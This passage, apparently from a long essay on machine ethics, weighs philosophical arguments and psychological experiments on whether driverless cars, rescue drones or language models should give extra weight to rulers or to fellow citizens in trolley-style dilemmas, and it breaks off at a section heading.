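Du Toit and Millum answer that fairness extends to the third parties too. If the child who depends on D will die without D, a rescuer who refuses to consider this gives the child's life no weight. They also deny that counting such benefits treats anyone merely as a means, because the rescuer still counts the patients' own lives. By contrast, a sweatshop owner who gives workers a break only so that they will make more clothes treats them merely as a means, since the owner doesn't care whether the break is good for them.

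They are less convincing, at least for rulers, about the complaint that useful people tend to be better off already. The surgeon in their example might be worse off than the other person who needs the drug, who could be a millionaire on holiday, but a ruler is nearly always better off than the people who would die in the ruler's place.

Brock allows that enough good for others can justify a choice even though it remains unfair. He would also give A only a proportional chance of being saved against the surgeon and the surgeon's patient together, which already lets the patient's life affect the result. So he and his critics disagree mainly about how large *pD* would have to be to justify saving a ruler, and less about whether it could ever be large enough.

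### Unreliable estimates and interested parties

Nobody knows *p* or *D*. Brock warns that once health planners start counting indirect effects, they have no obvious place to stop, and their estimates become less reliable the further they look. For a ruler, a tenfold error can reverse the answer. If *D* is 10,000, the machine should save the ruler over five others when *p* is 0.001, but save the five when *p* is 0.0001, and no expert could reliably tell those two chances apart for a particular ruler. The problem is worse for the largest disasters. If a war would kill 100 million people, an added chance of one in ten million is enough to justify saving the ruler over ten others.

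Persad and du Toit reply that an easy measurement is little use if it leaves out what matters. Polling a classroom is easier than polling a country, but it is a poor way to find out what the country wants. A consequentialist can add that a machine that ignores the possible crisis in effect estimates *p* as 0. That is true, but 0 is a sensible guess when it is unclear whether *p* is positive or negative.

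The errors may also be biased. Brock expects prejudice and self-interest to affect judgments of social value, and mentions that work in the home, typically done by women, tends to be undervalued. Rulers are unusually well placed to influence such judgments. A president who wants protection can commission a report that predicts chaos after the president's death. A more ruthless president can make the prediction come true by dismissing the deputy and jailing every rival, which raises *p* and therefore the weight given to the president's life.

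A consequentialist has reason to reject a rule that protects indispensable rulers if it encourages rulers to make themselves indispensable and more people die as a result. An independent body might do better by estimating *p* without interference from the ruler and refusing to count any danger the ruler created on purpose. This would sometimes mean more deaths after a particular accident, but a consequentialist could accept them to discourage rulers from creating such dangers. By the same reasoning, a consequentialist might build a machine that gives rulers no extra weight at all, because its forecasts would be too poor to improve on that rule.

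### People who will save others in the same emergency

Many guidelines for emergencies give priority to useful people. When flu vaccine ran short in 2004, American health departments put health workers on the priority list so they could keep treating the sick, according to Bioethics Today's *Pandemic Justice*. Du Toit and Millum note that the US government's 2005 plan for an influenza pandemic gave first priority to people who deliver care or produce medical countermeasures. A table in *Drug Shortage and Ethical Issues* lists instrumental value among the basic values for sharing out scarce medicine, but describes it as "not an independent value". On that account, nurses get priority because giving them medicine first helps achieve other aims, such as preventing deaths.

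Fenton's *Reciprocity and Resources* examines a different reason for putting health workers first, which is that society owes them a fair return for their services. That reason is based on their past work, so it could apply even to a nurse who will never work again. A ruler might claim a similar return for years of public service, but so might a soldier or a bus driver, and such a claim would not strengthen the argument from a future crisis.

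The emergency exception is more acceptable than the Seattle committee's rankings because a nurse in an epidemic will act against the same danger that threatens the other patients, will do it soon, will probably succeed, and is hard to replace. A ruler in the path of a runaway vehicle usually meets none of these conditions. The ruler won't save anyone from the vehicle, and the feared crisis is a separate event that may never happen. A nurse who will almost certainly save four patients and a ruler whose death brings a 1 in 2,500 chance of 10,000 deaths both have a *pD* of about 4, so the inequality gives the same result for both. But a hospital can check its estimate for the nurse against its records, while the figure for the ruler is close to a guess.

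Du Toit and Millum would object to requiring that everyone counted face the same danger. In one of their cases, a parent and child both have cystic fibrosis, and in another the child has a different fatal disease. The child's survival depends on the parent in both cases, so it would be odd to count the child only when the diseases match. They seem to be right in principle. The requirement is easier to defend as a safeguard against abuse, because people can check who is treating patients this week but not who will prevent a war in five years.

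Some rulers would qualify for the exception because other people's lives depend on a task only they can do. Suppose a dam is failing, only the president has the authority to order an evacuation, and a runaway truck is heading for the president. Saving the president is then much like vaccinating a nurse to keep her at work. But an engineer who alone knows how to open the sluice gates has just as good a case, and the president's case ends once the order has gone out. The exception applies to whoever has the task, whatever their rank. It also covers only rescue, so it doesn't allow a machine to drive at five people on a side street to keep a nurse at work.

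### Protecting an office or ranking people

Godwin ranks people by their qualities and by what they will do, so Fénelon's office as archbishop plays no part in the argument. If the valet had been about to write *Telemachus*, Godwin's point about the general good would have favoured the valet. A rule can instead protect whoever holds a certain office, whatever they are like.

One advantage of an office rule is that a legislature can publish it in advance without naming anyone. The rule also protects presidents from rival parties equally, and only while they hold office. It needs only one estimate of *pD*, which experts can debate at leisure, whereas ranking people requires a judgment about every person a machine might meet. Brock thinks indirect benefits are easier to defend in broad decisions about budgets than in a doctor's choice between two patients. But he notes that even if a health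 plan gave priority to a disease because it costs the economy a lot, without ranking any patients, some patients would still gain while others would lose out. An office rule for cars has the same difficulty, because it would always favor the current officeholder over whoever is on the other track.

Ordinary citizens who know they will never be the ruler might still agree to such a rule to reduce their own chance of dying in a crisis. The condition is slightly stricter for them. Following the rule kills *n* of them and saves *pD* of them on average, so *pD* must be greater than *n*, rather than *n* − 1, because they can't count the ruler's survival as one of their own lives saved.

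An office rule protects tyrants and ceremonial monarchs as well as able presidents. It may also be unnecessary, since a country can name a line of successors. If they take over smoothly, *p* is small and there is little reason to let five citizens die to save the current ruler. The case for an office rule is strongest in countries where succession is unreliable, but rulers in those countries also have the most to gain from keeping it unreliable.

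An experimenter can test whether a machine protects the office or ranks people by describing the same president on the last day of the term and on the day after, making clear that the former president no longer has any influence. If the machine protects the office, the former president's weight should fall to 1, the weight of an ordinary person, and the new president's should rise. If the former president still counts for more than one ordinary person, the machine is ranking people.

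## Arguments about saving one citizen instead of many foreigners

Godwin argued that a rescuer should leave his own mother in a fire to save Fénelon. Goodin (1988) remarks in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* that few people, then or now, have accepted that conclusion as calmly as Godwin did. Most people think a mother has a special claim to her child's help, but it is much less clear that a stranger has one merely by being a fellow citizen.

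### National partiality and equal worth

National partiality means giving some priority to the interests of fellow nationals over those of foreigners. McMahan's *The Limits of National Partiality* places it between two clearer cases: parents favouring their own children, which nearly everyone accepts, and people favouring members of their own race, which most people condemn.

The philosopher Bernard Gert, in a definition discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls someone impartial toward a group in a certain respect if their actions don't depend on which members of the group benefit or suffer. By this definition, a machine could be impartial among the citizens of country A and still favour all of them over the citizens of country B.

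People can defend national partiality without saying that foreigners are worth less. McMahan explains that everyone may matter equally even though how we should treat someone depends partly on our relation to them. Reasons based on such relations are agent-relative, like David's reason for keeping his own drug. A Kenyan may have a special reason to save a fellow Kenyan, and a Peruvian to save a fellow Peruvian. McMahan calls this view universalist because it gives every nation the same permission. He thinks the claim that only one nation may favour its own people isn't worth discussing.

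An experimenter has to vary the machine's owner as well as the victims. Suppose a machine with a Kenyan owner saves one Kenyan over three Peruvians. If the same machine with a Peruvian owner would save one Peruvian over three Kenyans, it is following a universalist rule, one that favours each owner's compatriots in the same way. If it saves one Kenyan over three Peruvians whoever owns it, it gives Kenyan lives more weight, and no universalist defence of partiality supports that.

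### Reasons for favouring fellow citizens

Many philosophers think certain relationships create associative duties, which people owe to each other but not to outsiders. Thomas Hurka applied this idea to nations in *The justification of national partiality*. *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* (Davis, 2021) summarises Hurka as arguing that people have reason to favour those with whom they share a history of doing good or suffering evil. This reason is stronger the more they have interacted and the more good they have done together.

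Most fellow citizens never meet. They may share a language, customs and values, but McMahan doubts that this gives them special duties to each other. He cites experiments in which people favoured members of their own group merely because psychologists had told them that they all overestimated the number of dots on a screen. A warm feeling toward fellow members is therefore poor evidence of a duty to them. Many citizens also lack the values that supposedly unite the nation, and many foreigners hold them. McMahan thinks shared values could permit a little partiality but could not require it. If they did require it, two philosophers who both valued rational argument would have special duties to each other, and either could end those duties by converting to mysticism.

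The political theorist David Miller argues in *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality* that critics who call nationality "morally arbitrary" assume what they need to prove. That is a fair reply to a quick dismissal, but it doesn't explain how much a stranger's nationality should count when lives are at stake.

McMahan prefers an argument from reciprocity. Citizens benefit because others pay taxes, obey the law and keep institutions running, and fairness requires them to do their part in return. He adds a duty of gratitude to the nation, which has given its members a language and a culture, among other things. But people owe this duty to the nation rather than to each other, so it gives them reason to help individual citizens only as a way of helping the nation flourish. A country of 50 million will flourish about as well whether or not one particular citizen survives, so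 gratitude gives a machine little reason to save that person.

Goodin objects that reciprocity picks out the wrong people. If duties depended on contributions, a country would owe protection to a foreign worker who had spent decades helping to run its hospitals, but not to a citizen born with a severe disability who will always need more from others than they can give back. Societies often do the opposite, and most people are glad that they protect the disabled citizen. A machine that applied reciprocity would need to check evidence of contribution, such as tax records, instead of citizenship. It might save a foreign nurse who has worked in country A for twenty years over a citizen of A who left as a baby.

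Goodin thinks states have special duties to their citizens for a more practical reason. When someone is drowning off a crowded beach, everyone has a duty to help, but if hundreds of people swim out at once, they will get in each other's way. So people appoint a lifeguard. The lifeguard's special duty is everyone's general duty, assigned to one person who can carry it out well. Hospitals assign patients to doctors for the same reason. On Goodin's "assigned responsibility" model, national borders match each person with a state that will protect them.

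Goodin also uses the model to explain when the special duty should give way. He compares refugees to a patient who is missing from every doctor's list because of a clerical error and is therefore the responsibility of all the doctors. He argues that if a state has too many people and too few resources, other states should help it. He concludes that in the present world it is often wrong to put compatriots first.

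McMahan finds this kind of argument inadequate as an account of special relationships in general, since efficiency is not why parents look after their children. This objection has less force against states, which are largely administrative arrangements. McMahan also points out that people in rich countries can often do more for poor people abroad than those people's own families and compatriots can, and Goodin accepts this.

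The assigned responsibility model gives very little support to saving the one citizen, because many citizens of B are about to die, B's rescuers aren't there, and only the machine can help. Those citizens are like the patient on nobody's list. Similarly, a lifeguard who leaves one swimmer to save ten at the next beach, which has no lifeguard, is still doing a lifeguard's job.

A different defence is that a state acts as its citizens' agent, much as a lawyer acts for a client. Davis imagines a plane crash on a remote island, with survivors of many nationalities, including two compatriots who were on separate holidays. Davis thinks neither has a reason to favour the other when sharing out scarce supplies, since their nationality has nothing to do with their situation. But if a ship with limited room arrives from the navy of the two compatriots' country, its crew may have reason to take them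 first. The crew of a fishing boat who merely come from that country should go by need.

The navy differs from the fishing boat because it is an institution that the citizens share and pay for. Davis calls national partiality *scope restricted*, meaning it applies only within the life that citizens share as citizens. He compares fellow citizens to members of a trade union, who have reason to support each other in pay negotiations but not in refinancing their mortgages.

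A cosmopolitan, who thinks national borders don't change what people fundamentally owe each other, can answer that acting for clients gives an agent no new permissions. If one citizen may not favour another on the island, it is odd that millions of them could acquire the permission by buying a ship. Davis would say that buying it together changes their relationship. This has some force, because people who have paid for an ambulance service may expect it to come when they call. But Goodin notes that lawyers may press their clients' claims as hard as they can only if everyone else has a lawyer too. The same condition applies here, and it isn't met when 1,000 foreigners are drowning and no other ship is coming.

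### Refusing to help foreigners and killing them

All these defences are most plausible when a state is handing out help. The Covid-19 pandemic made this a practical question, and Omnia's *Nationalism in Times of Crisis* reports that four philosophers coined the term "crisis nationalism" for putting compatriots first in such an emergency. Harming foreigners for a compatriot's benefit is much harder to defend. CEME's *And Who is My Neighbour?* rejects the view that people owe foreigners exactly what they owe compatriots, but it still accepts universal duties and describes them as mainly negative, meaning duties to refrain from acts such as harming others.

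Goodin goes further and argues that duties not to harm foreigners are in some ways stricter than duties not to harm compatriots. He uses international law as a rough guide to settled moral opinion. A state may conscript its own citizens, take their property for public use if it compensates them, and allow factory fumes or a dam to damage their land. It may not do these things to foreigners across the border. When Goodin wrote, American law limited the liability of a nuclear power station's operator to $560 million. If a meltdown in Detroit had spread pollution to Canada, that limit would not have applied to Canadian victims under international law.

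The usual explanation is that citizens accept such burdens because they also share in the benefits. Foreigners don't share in the benefits, so a state has no right to impose the burdens on them. Turning a runaway vehicle away from a citizen and toward foreigners is much like building a chimney that sends its smoke across the border.

Miller defends national partiality in general, but in a passage that Davis quotes, he says it would be wrong to switch a trolley from a track where it threatens a compatriot to one where it threatens a foreigner. He thinks morality here requires "strict impartiality at least as far as nationality is concerned". McMahan thinks partiality is also restricted within families. A parent may save their own child instead of two strangers' children, but may not kill a child to provide organs for two of their own. McMahan expects the restriction to be tighter for compatriots,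 because nationality is a weaker tie.

Hurka is more permissive. In one of his cases, which Davis discusses, someone can stop a murderous attacker only by throwing a grenade that will also kill an innocent bystander. A stranger to the victim may not throw it, but Hurka thinks the victim's father may, even if it kills more than one bystander, so long as he isn't aiming at them. He thinks a nation at war may likewise give some preference to its own civilians over enemy civilians it will kill as a side effect.

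David Lefkowitz replies that the example should not involve a father. He thinks it is wrong to throw the grenade if the thrower is only the victim's compatriot and the bystander is a foreigner. Cécile Fabre describes a man, André, who can defend his life in two ways. Either will kill his attacker, but one will also kill Bernard, a compatriot, and the other Werner, a German. Fabre denies that André may give Bernard's life more weight because they share a nationality.

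Davis accepts these judgments but doesn't think they settle what a nation may do in war. A war threatens the institutions that citizens share, and the enemy often attacks people because of their nationality, which makes the tie between fellow citizens relevant. Davis admits that this doesn't show the tie is strong enough to justify killing anyone. Steinhoff, in *When May Soldiers Participate in War?*, thinks that people who inflict certain kinds of harm may give special weight to those for whom they have special responsibilities. He uses this to argue that soldiers on both sides of a war can sometimes be justified in fighting.

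Davis's argument doesn't make nationality relevant in the citizen dilemma, because a runaway vehicle isn't a war and threatens the citizen by chance. If terrorists had aimed the vehicle at the citizen because of the citizen's nationality, Davis might consider nationality relevant, but someone would still have to show that it could justify killing a crowd of foreigners.

### Who is in the vehicle's path

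In the standard citizen dilemma, a machine will leave the trolley on course toward the citizen whether it tries to save the most lives or refuses to kill, and the same two rules also favor staying on course in the ruler dilemma. Miller would object to turning the trolley toward even one foreigner. A machine that turns it toward many shows a very strong preference for the citizen, because it has overridden both the number of lives at stake and the objection to killing.

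The swapped version, in which the vehicle is heading for many foreigners and one citizen is on the side track, is harder to interpret. If the machine doesn't turn the vehicle, it may only be following a rule against killing. An experimenter can test this by replacing the citizen with another foreigner. If the machine turns the vehicle toward one foreigner but not toward one citizen, its choice depends on nationality.

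Letting several foreigners die to spare one citizen seems at first easier to defend than turning a vehicle toward foreigners. Many philosophers think a bystander may turn the trolley toward the one person but has no duty to do so. When help is optional, people have wide freedom to favour those close to them. McMahan's example is a parent who buys an expensive toy for their own child when the money would do more good for poorer children. Perhaps a designer could likewise decline to save foreigners whenever saving them would kill a citizen.

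But this policy spares a citizen on the side track and kills a foreigner in the same place. It therefore gives citizens better protection against being killed, which Miller's strict impartiality rules out. To avoid this, a designer must either allow the turn regardless of who is on the side track or never allow it. The machine may decline an optional rescue only if it would also decline when the lone person is foreign.

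The choice changes again if a driverless car resembles Foot's driver, who will kill somebody either way, because its position is then close to André's. Someone who agrees with Fabre will ignore nationality and look for another reason to choose, most obviously that one side has many people and the other has only one.

### How large a preference could be

Partiality toward citizens is easiest to defend when everyone is already in danger and the machine can rescue only one side. Even then, "citizens first" can mean several rules, and the table shows whom each would save.

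| Rule | 1 citizen or 2 foreigners | 1 citizen or 10 foreigners | 1 citizen or 1,000 foreigners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality only breaks ties | Foreigners | Foreigners | Foreigners |
| A citizen counts as 2 people | Tie | Foreigners | Foreigners |
| A citizen counts as 20 people | Citizen | Citizen | Foreigners |
| Citizens have absolute priority | Citizen | Citizen | Citizen |

The tie-breaking rule favors citizens only when the two sides have the same number of people, and otherwise gives the same result as equal weight. Many people who say that a state should put its citizens first may mean only this. The absolute rule lets 1,000 foreigners die to save one citizen, and McMahan calls it implausibly extreme.

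None of the defences gives an exact number of foreigners that one citizen should count for, but they suggest some limits. If a parent may save their own child over two strangers, the child counts for at least as much as two strangers. Nationality is a weaker tie than parenthood, so a fellow citizen should count for less than the child. In Hurka's argument, the strength of a tie depends on how much people have done together, and two citizens who have never met have done very little together.

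Reciprocity might support a stronger claim if citizens have paid for the rescue service. They would be a little like the five people in Taurek's drug case who had a contract for the drug. Yet a rescue contract is usually a promise to make a reasonable effort, and few subscribers would expect the crew to sail past 1,000 drowning people to reach them. On Goodin's model, the preference for citizens should be just large enough to keep the system of protectors working. If B can have its own boat there in ten minutes, A's boat should collect A's citizen and leave the others to B. If nobody else is coming, A's boat has little reason to do anything but save the larger number.

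Even a state that cares only about its own citizens has a reason to keep the preference small. Suppose A and B both run rescue drones in the same sea, and two accidents happen. In one, A's drone can save one citizen of A or *n* citizens of B. In the other, B's drone can save one citizen of B or *n* citizens of A. If both drones favour their own, each country loses *n* people. If both save the larger group, each country loses one. So whenever partiality changes the outcome, it costs each country

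*n* − 1

lives over the pair of accidents. With 1,000 people in the larger group, that is 999 lives each. Breaking ties by nationality costs nothing, because *n* is then 1. Two countries in this position should agree to count everyone equally and use nationality only for ties.

This argument fails when the countries' positions are unequal, because a rich country whose citizens seldom need a poor country's drones has less to gain from the agreement. A cosmopolitan would say that the poor country's citizens deserve equal treatment anyway, and under Goodin's model the rich country would have to stand in for the protector they lack.

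A bias toward staying on course can hide a national preference, just as it can distort the estimate of how much weight a machine gives a ruler's life. Suppose a machine values one citizen as much as two foreigners, but diverts a vehicle only when the gain exceeds the value of one ordinary life. It will never divert the vehicle away from the citizen, so an experimenter who saw only the standard version might conclude that the machine had no national preference.

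### Soldiers and foreign civilians

Armies face a version of this problem when they can reduce the risk to foreign civilians only by increasing the risk to their own soldiers. Asa Kasher, a professor of professional ethics at Tel Aviv University, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, set out a policy for such cases in *Military Ethics of Fighting Terror* (2005). The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer argued against it in May 2009, a few months after an Israeli operation in Gaza. They proposed that an army fighting near the other side's noncombatants should take "the same care as if your citizens were noncombatants" (quoted in Rocker, *Bombing civilians*, 2009).

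Kasher and Yadlin replied in The New York Review of Books that Margalit and Walzer had misdescribed their view, which was not that the safety of Israeli soldiers always comes before the safety of enemy civilians. Where a state has effective control of a territory, they said, it is responsible for everyone who lives there, citizen or not. Elsewhere, its army must try to limit civilian deaths and accept some burden in doing so, but it need not endanger soldiers' lives. Their examples of such efforts were leaflets, warning fire and more than 150,000 telephone calls to people living near the targets. Once the army has made these efforts, they argued, the state is not justified in putting a soldier in more danger to protect civilians outside its control. A soldier is "a citizen in uniform", they wrote, and a conscript in particular can demand a reason for the state to risk his life.

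Kasher and Yadlin also accused Margalit and Walzer of abolishing the doctrine of double effect. This doctrine permits an attack on a military target that will also kill civilians, if the attacker doesn't intend their deaths and the number isn't out of proportion to the military gain. Police may not bomb a house full of citizens to kill a criminal, so if an army must treat all civilians as its own citizens, Kasher and Yadlin argued, it may never cause such deaths, and terrorists will have every reason to hide among civilians.

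Margalit and Walzer replied that effective control was a distraction, because an army wouldn't need to attack a place it already controlled. They had imagined the Lebanese group Hezbollah seizing an Israeli kibbutz, where Israel would have legal authority but no control. They argued that if Israeli soldiers would have to take risks to protect civilians there, they must do so elsewhere too. Telephoning civilians to tell them to leave is not enough, because some stay behind. They may be old or ill, have relatives to care for, fear looters or have nowhere to go. An army has to find out whether the civilians have left, which usually puts soldiers in danger.

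Margalit and Walzer accepted that states have special duties to their citizens. In their view, Israel could send soldiers to rescue hostages at Entebbe, in Uganda, without promising to do the same for foreigners. In a later exchange with Avineri, Sternhell and colleagues, they added that the United States should provide health care for Americans but does not owe it to Afghans. But they argued that when soldiers *impose* risks on civilians, the civilians' citizenship makes no difference.

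This is again the distinction between aid and harm, which answers much of Kasher and Yadlin's case. A special duty to defend citizens explains why a state may send soldiers to Entebbe, but not why it may let a shell fall closer to a foreign family than to a family at home. The proposed rule requires the same care for both groups, though it doesn't forbid all civilian deaths. If an army would accept one more soldier's death to spare ten of its own civilians, it should accept one to spare ten foreign civilians.

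Kasher and Yadlin are more convincing when they argue that soldiers have claims of their own. A reader wrote to The New York Review of Books that Israel's army consists mostly of conscripts, whom he regarded as civilians bearing arms, and that professional soldiers accept the chance of death as an occupational risk. Conscription is a reason to limit how much danger any army may ask conscripts to face, but not to make that limit depend on the nationality of the people they would be protecting.

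According to Lucas (2025), in *Proportionality and Necessity in Israel's Invasion of Gaza*, McMahan argued that Israel's campaign harmed too many Palestinian civilians for the number of Israeli lives it saved, even if Israelis could give their compatriots' lives extra weight. Lucas rejects this conclusion and criticises McMahan's treatment of associative duties, among other things. The size of the extra weight matters because a large enough one would make almost any campaign proportionate.

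If a robot goes in place of a soldier, much of the disagreement between Kasher and Yadlin and their critics disappears. A robot can wait, look through another window or draw fire to check who is inside. Losing it costs the state money but risks no soldier's life, and Kasher and Yadlin already accept that an army should bear costs of that sort. Writing about American restrictions on air strikes in Afghanistan, McMahan suggests that if soldiers' safety has any priority, it is more coherent for soldiers to claim that priority themselves than for a state to grant it to them. A robot can't make that claim because it has no life to protect.

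### Whose agent the machine is

In the citizen dilemma, the machine's owner is from country A, but the kind of owner and the machine's purpose matter a good deal.

A rescue drone owned by A's coastguard is the closest match to Davis's navy ship. A's citizens share it and pay for it, and their state has assigned it to protect them. Associative duties, reciprocity, assigned responsibility and the argument from agency can all apply. They would justify rescuing a citizen first when the numbers are equal, and perhaps when there are slightly more foreigners.

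The drone should ignore nationality when it is working inside A. The foreigners it meets there are mostly residents and visitors whom A has let in, and Davis thinks a country usually admits such people on the understanding that it will treat them as its own while they stay. Kasher and Yadlin reach the same result because A has effective control there. Goodin's account of international law also supports it, since under that account a state must protect foreigners on its territory to a minimum standard, however badly it treats its citizens. The drone may therefore consider nationality only abroad or at sea, and even there it may not kill foreigners to save the citizen.

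A privately owned car is more like the fishing boat. Its owner and the person in its path happen to be compatriots, like the two holidaymakers on the island. Someone might object that the owner benefits from A's schools and roads and owes other citizens something in return. Davis considers the same objection about the fishermen and replies that almost anything a citizen does has some connection with state institutions. If such a weak connection justified partiality, partiality would have no limits. The owner can repay fellow citizens by paying taxes, and doesn't need a car that favors them.

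If the person in danger is the owner's daughter, Hurka would presumably let the owner do things to save her that a stranger may not. This permission comes from being her parent, and her nationality adds nothing to it. Whether a car may do these things on the owner's behalf is a separate question, since the other people on the road never agreed to be less important than the owner's family.

A government could try to change this by requiring every car on its roads to favour citizens. The preference would then come from a public institution, as the navy's does. But the cars would mostly be choosing among people inside the country, where even a state drone should be impartial. They would also be choosing whom to hit.

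The defences of favouring citizens apply least well to language models. A model is not an agent of a country's citizens just because the company that runs it is based there. People in many countries use these models, pay for them and wrote the text from which they learned. Under reciprocity, a model would owe something to all of these people, and more to heavy contributors than to people who happen to be citizens of a particular state. Nobody has assigned the model to protect one country's people and left other models to protect the rest.

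The model might instead act on behalf of its user. When a Kenyan official asks how to share out rescue boats, the model can take account of the official's duties to Kenyans without having those duties itself, as a foreign lawyer would. It should do the same for a Peruvian official. If country A's coastguard uses the model to direct its drones, the model may show any partiality the coastguard is allowed to show. When a question names two nationalities but no user, owner or employer, the model has no one's special ties to act on. Preferring one country's citizens would then just be ranking lives by nationality, most plainly if the model applied a fixed exchange rate between countries.

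## Experiments that vary the victims' group and standing

Arguments about rulers and compatriots often rest on claims about what most people think of a particular case. Psychologists have tested some of these claims by giving people versions of one dilemma that differ in who the victims are. The decision-maker in the dilemma is a human in most of the experiments and a robot in a few.

### Five ordinary people against one

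To interpret answers about unequal victims, an experimenter needs to know how people answer when the victims are equal. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected the largest set of such answers for *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants*. They used the Moral Machine website, which is best known for its survey about driverless cars but also offered three traditional trolley cases. In "Switch", a man can divert a trolley from five workers onto a track with one. In "Loop", he can do the same, but the side track leads back to the five, and the one worker's body stops the trolley. In "Footbridge", he can save the five only by pushing a large man in front of the trolley.

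On average across the countries, 81% of people would sacrifice the one in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries, but the percentages varied. In Switch, 82% of participants in Germany would sacrifice the one, compared with 58% in China, according to the Max Planck Society's *Sacrifice one person in order to save five?* (2020). People were less willing where it is hard to form new relationships. Awad and colleagues suggest this is because endorsing a sacrifice makes a person look untrustworthy, which is riskier where friends are hard to replace. If so, some answers reflect social pressure as well as a judgment about lives. The participants were volunteers, and the researchers estimate that a third were young, college-educated men.

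About 19% of people, then, leave the trolley on its course even when all six victims are ordinary strangers. If an experimenter put a president on the side track and 30% of respondents refused to divert the trolley, only about 11 percentage points of that could be due to the president's rank. Among Chinese respondents, 42% refuse to sacrifice an ordinary worker, so the same 30% would suggest that they were more willing to sacrifice a president than a worker. Each experiment therefore needs its own control group, drawn from the same population, that reads about an ordinary person.

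### High and low standing

Petrinovich, O'Neill and Jorgensen (1993), in *An empirical study of moral intuitions*, gave university students a questionnaire about two dilemmas to find which factors most affected their answers. The strongest were whether the victims were human, whether they were Nazis, and whether they were the respondent's relatives. The number of victims was in the next strongest group of factors. The victims' membership of an elite and the difference between acting and doing nothing had statistically significant but weak effects. O'Neill et al. (1998), in *A preliminary cross-cultural study of moral intuitions*, found that Taiwanese students answered much as several American samples had.

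This is some evidence that most students would not sacrifice several citizens to save a ruler. But the ranking depends on which contrasts the questionnaire includes. A Nazi differs from an ordinary person far more than three victims differ from two, so political views could rank above numbers for that reason alone. The ranking also can't be turned into a weight for a ruler's life, and a member of an elite is not a head of state, whose death might start a war.

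Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, described the options to half their participants in terms of killing and to the other half in terms of saving. The wording strongly influenced the answers, even though the outcomes were identical. People may therefore answer a ruler dilemma differently when an option is worded as "save the president" than when the same option is worded as "kill five citizens".

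Cikara, Farnsworth and colleagues (2010), in *On the wrong side of the trolley track*, varied both the person who dies and the five who live, choosing groups by how warm and competent people think their members are. Participants found it most acceptable to save members of their own group who seemed warm and competent, such as Americans. They found it most acceptable to sacrifice, and least acceptable to save, people who seemed neither, such as the homeless. When participants considered sacrificing such a person to save members of their own group, brain scans showed activity in regions associated with difficult trade-offs.

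Participants gave less weight to the lives of homeless people in this experiment, while elite standing made little difference in the earlier one. The two results are compatible, because people may give less weight to those at the bottom of society without giving extra weight to those at the top. The comparison between Americans and homeless people mixes standing with group membership, since Americans were also the participants' own group. It is also hard to extend to rulers, who may seem competent without seeming warm. Someone can also rate one killing as more acceptable than another but refuse to do either.

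### Race, and what people say should count

Before running any dilemmas, Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009), in *The motivated use of moral principles*, asked 238 students at the University of California, Irvine, which facts about a victim should affect a decision to harm someone for a greater good. Most students (87%) said race should not affect the decision, and the same share said this of nationality, but 62% considered age relevant.

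The researchers then gave 88 students a variant of the footbridge case. In one version, a man throws Tyrone Payton in front of the trolley to save 100 members of the New York Philharmonic. In the other, he throws Chip Ellsworth III to save 100 members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The names were meant to suggest that the first victim was Black and the second white, without mentioning race. Students used seven-point scales to rate how justified the sacrifice was and how much they agreed with general principles, such as never killing innocent people even for a better result.

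The more liberal students were more willing to accept the sacrifice when the victim was Chip. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in about 2 of 1,000 experiments. The more conservative students showed no reliable difference, but many of them were probably moderates because the sample leaned left.

The first experiment changed the race of the people saved along with the race of the victim. A second, with 176 students and members of the public, changed only the victim's name. In its scenario, the passengers of an overloaded lifeboat can stay afloat only by throwing out an injured man who will die anyway. Liberals were again more willing to sacrifice Chip. Of the members of the public, 92% said they would not have answered differently if the man had been of another race.

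Uhlmann and colleagues think liberals were reacting against anti-Black prejudice. That is plausible, but the name Chip Ellsworth III also suggests wealth. Respondents who correctly guessed the victim's race showed the same pattern, which confirms that they noticed race but doesn't rule out an effect of class. This is a serious limitation for anyone interested in social standing. Including a white victim with a working-class name would have helped to separate the two effects.

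In a third experiment, 38 students read both versions of the trolley case, one after the other. Nearly all answered consistently, and 24 gave exactly the same ratings both times. But liberals who read the Tyrone version first tended to reject both sacrifices, while those who began with Chip were more accepting of both. Every student wrote that race should not affect the decision.

People can believe that a feature is irrelevant even while it influences their answers, and asking them to compare two cases side by side can hide that influence. The same could happen with a language model. If a tester asks about the ruler and the ordinary citizen in one conversation, the model may keep its second answer consistent with its first. Asking about each in a separate conversation is safer.

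### One Spaniard against five Europeans

The human experiment closest to the citizen dilemma comes from Swann et al. (2010), who studied identity fusion, an unusually strong tie to a group. They showed people several pictures of the relation between self and country, and called those who picked the one with the self completely inside the country "fused" with Spain.

In one experiment, 207 Spanish students imagined a trolley about to kill five Europeans. They could let the five die, divert the trolley toward one Spaniard, or jump in front of it themselves.

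| Choice | Fused with Spain (84 people) | Not fused (123 people) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let five Europeans die | 32.1% | 62.6% | 50.2% |
| Sacrifice one Spaniard | 4.8% | 13.8% | 10.1% |
| Sacrifice oneself | 63.1% | 23.6% | 39.6% |

Only one student in ten would sacrifice the Spaniard, compared with 81% who would sacrifice the lone worker in Switch. The gap exaggerates any national preference because the students could also choose to jump, and some who chose that might otherwise have diverted the trolley.

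Students who let the five die when all three options were open presumably preferred that to killing the Spaniard, and would have chosen it again if jumping were impossible. So at most 103 of the 207 students, just under 50%, would have diverted the trolley without the option to jump. Even this upper limit is far below 81%, but the two samples are very different, and about 80% of the Spanish students were women. The experiment also had no control group that read about a lone victim who was not Spanish, so it is impossible to tell how much of the reluctance was about killing a Spaniard and how much was about killing anybody.

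Another of the experiments separates nationality from number more cleanly. Two trolleys are heading for five Europeans and five Americans, and the participant can die to save one group or do nothing. Of 66 Spaniards, 26 would jump for the Europeans and none for the Americans. Among fused participants, 88% would jump for the Europeans. Since the groups are the same size and the participant would die to save either one, only the victims' group can explain the difference. The participants' general feelings about Americans did not account for it.

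Because the numbers are equal, people who use nationality only to break ties would give the same answers as people with an extreme preference. The experimenters did not add Americans to the other track to find the point at which people would switch, so the result doesn't show how much weight people give a European life.

### Civilians on two sides of a war

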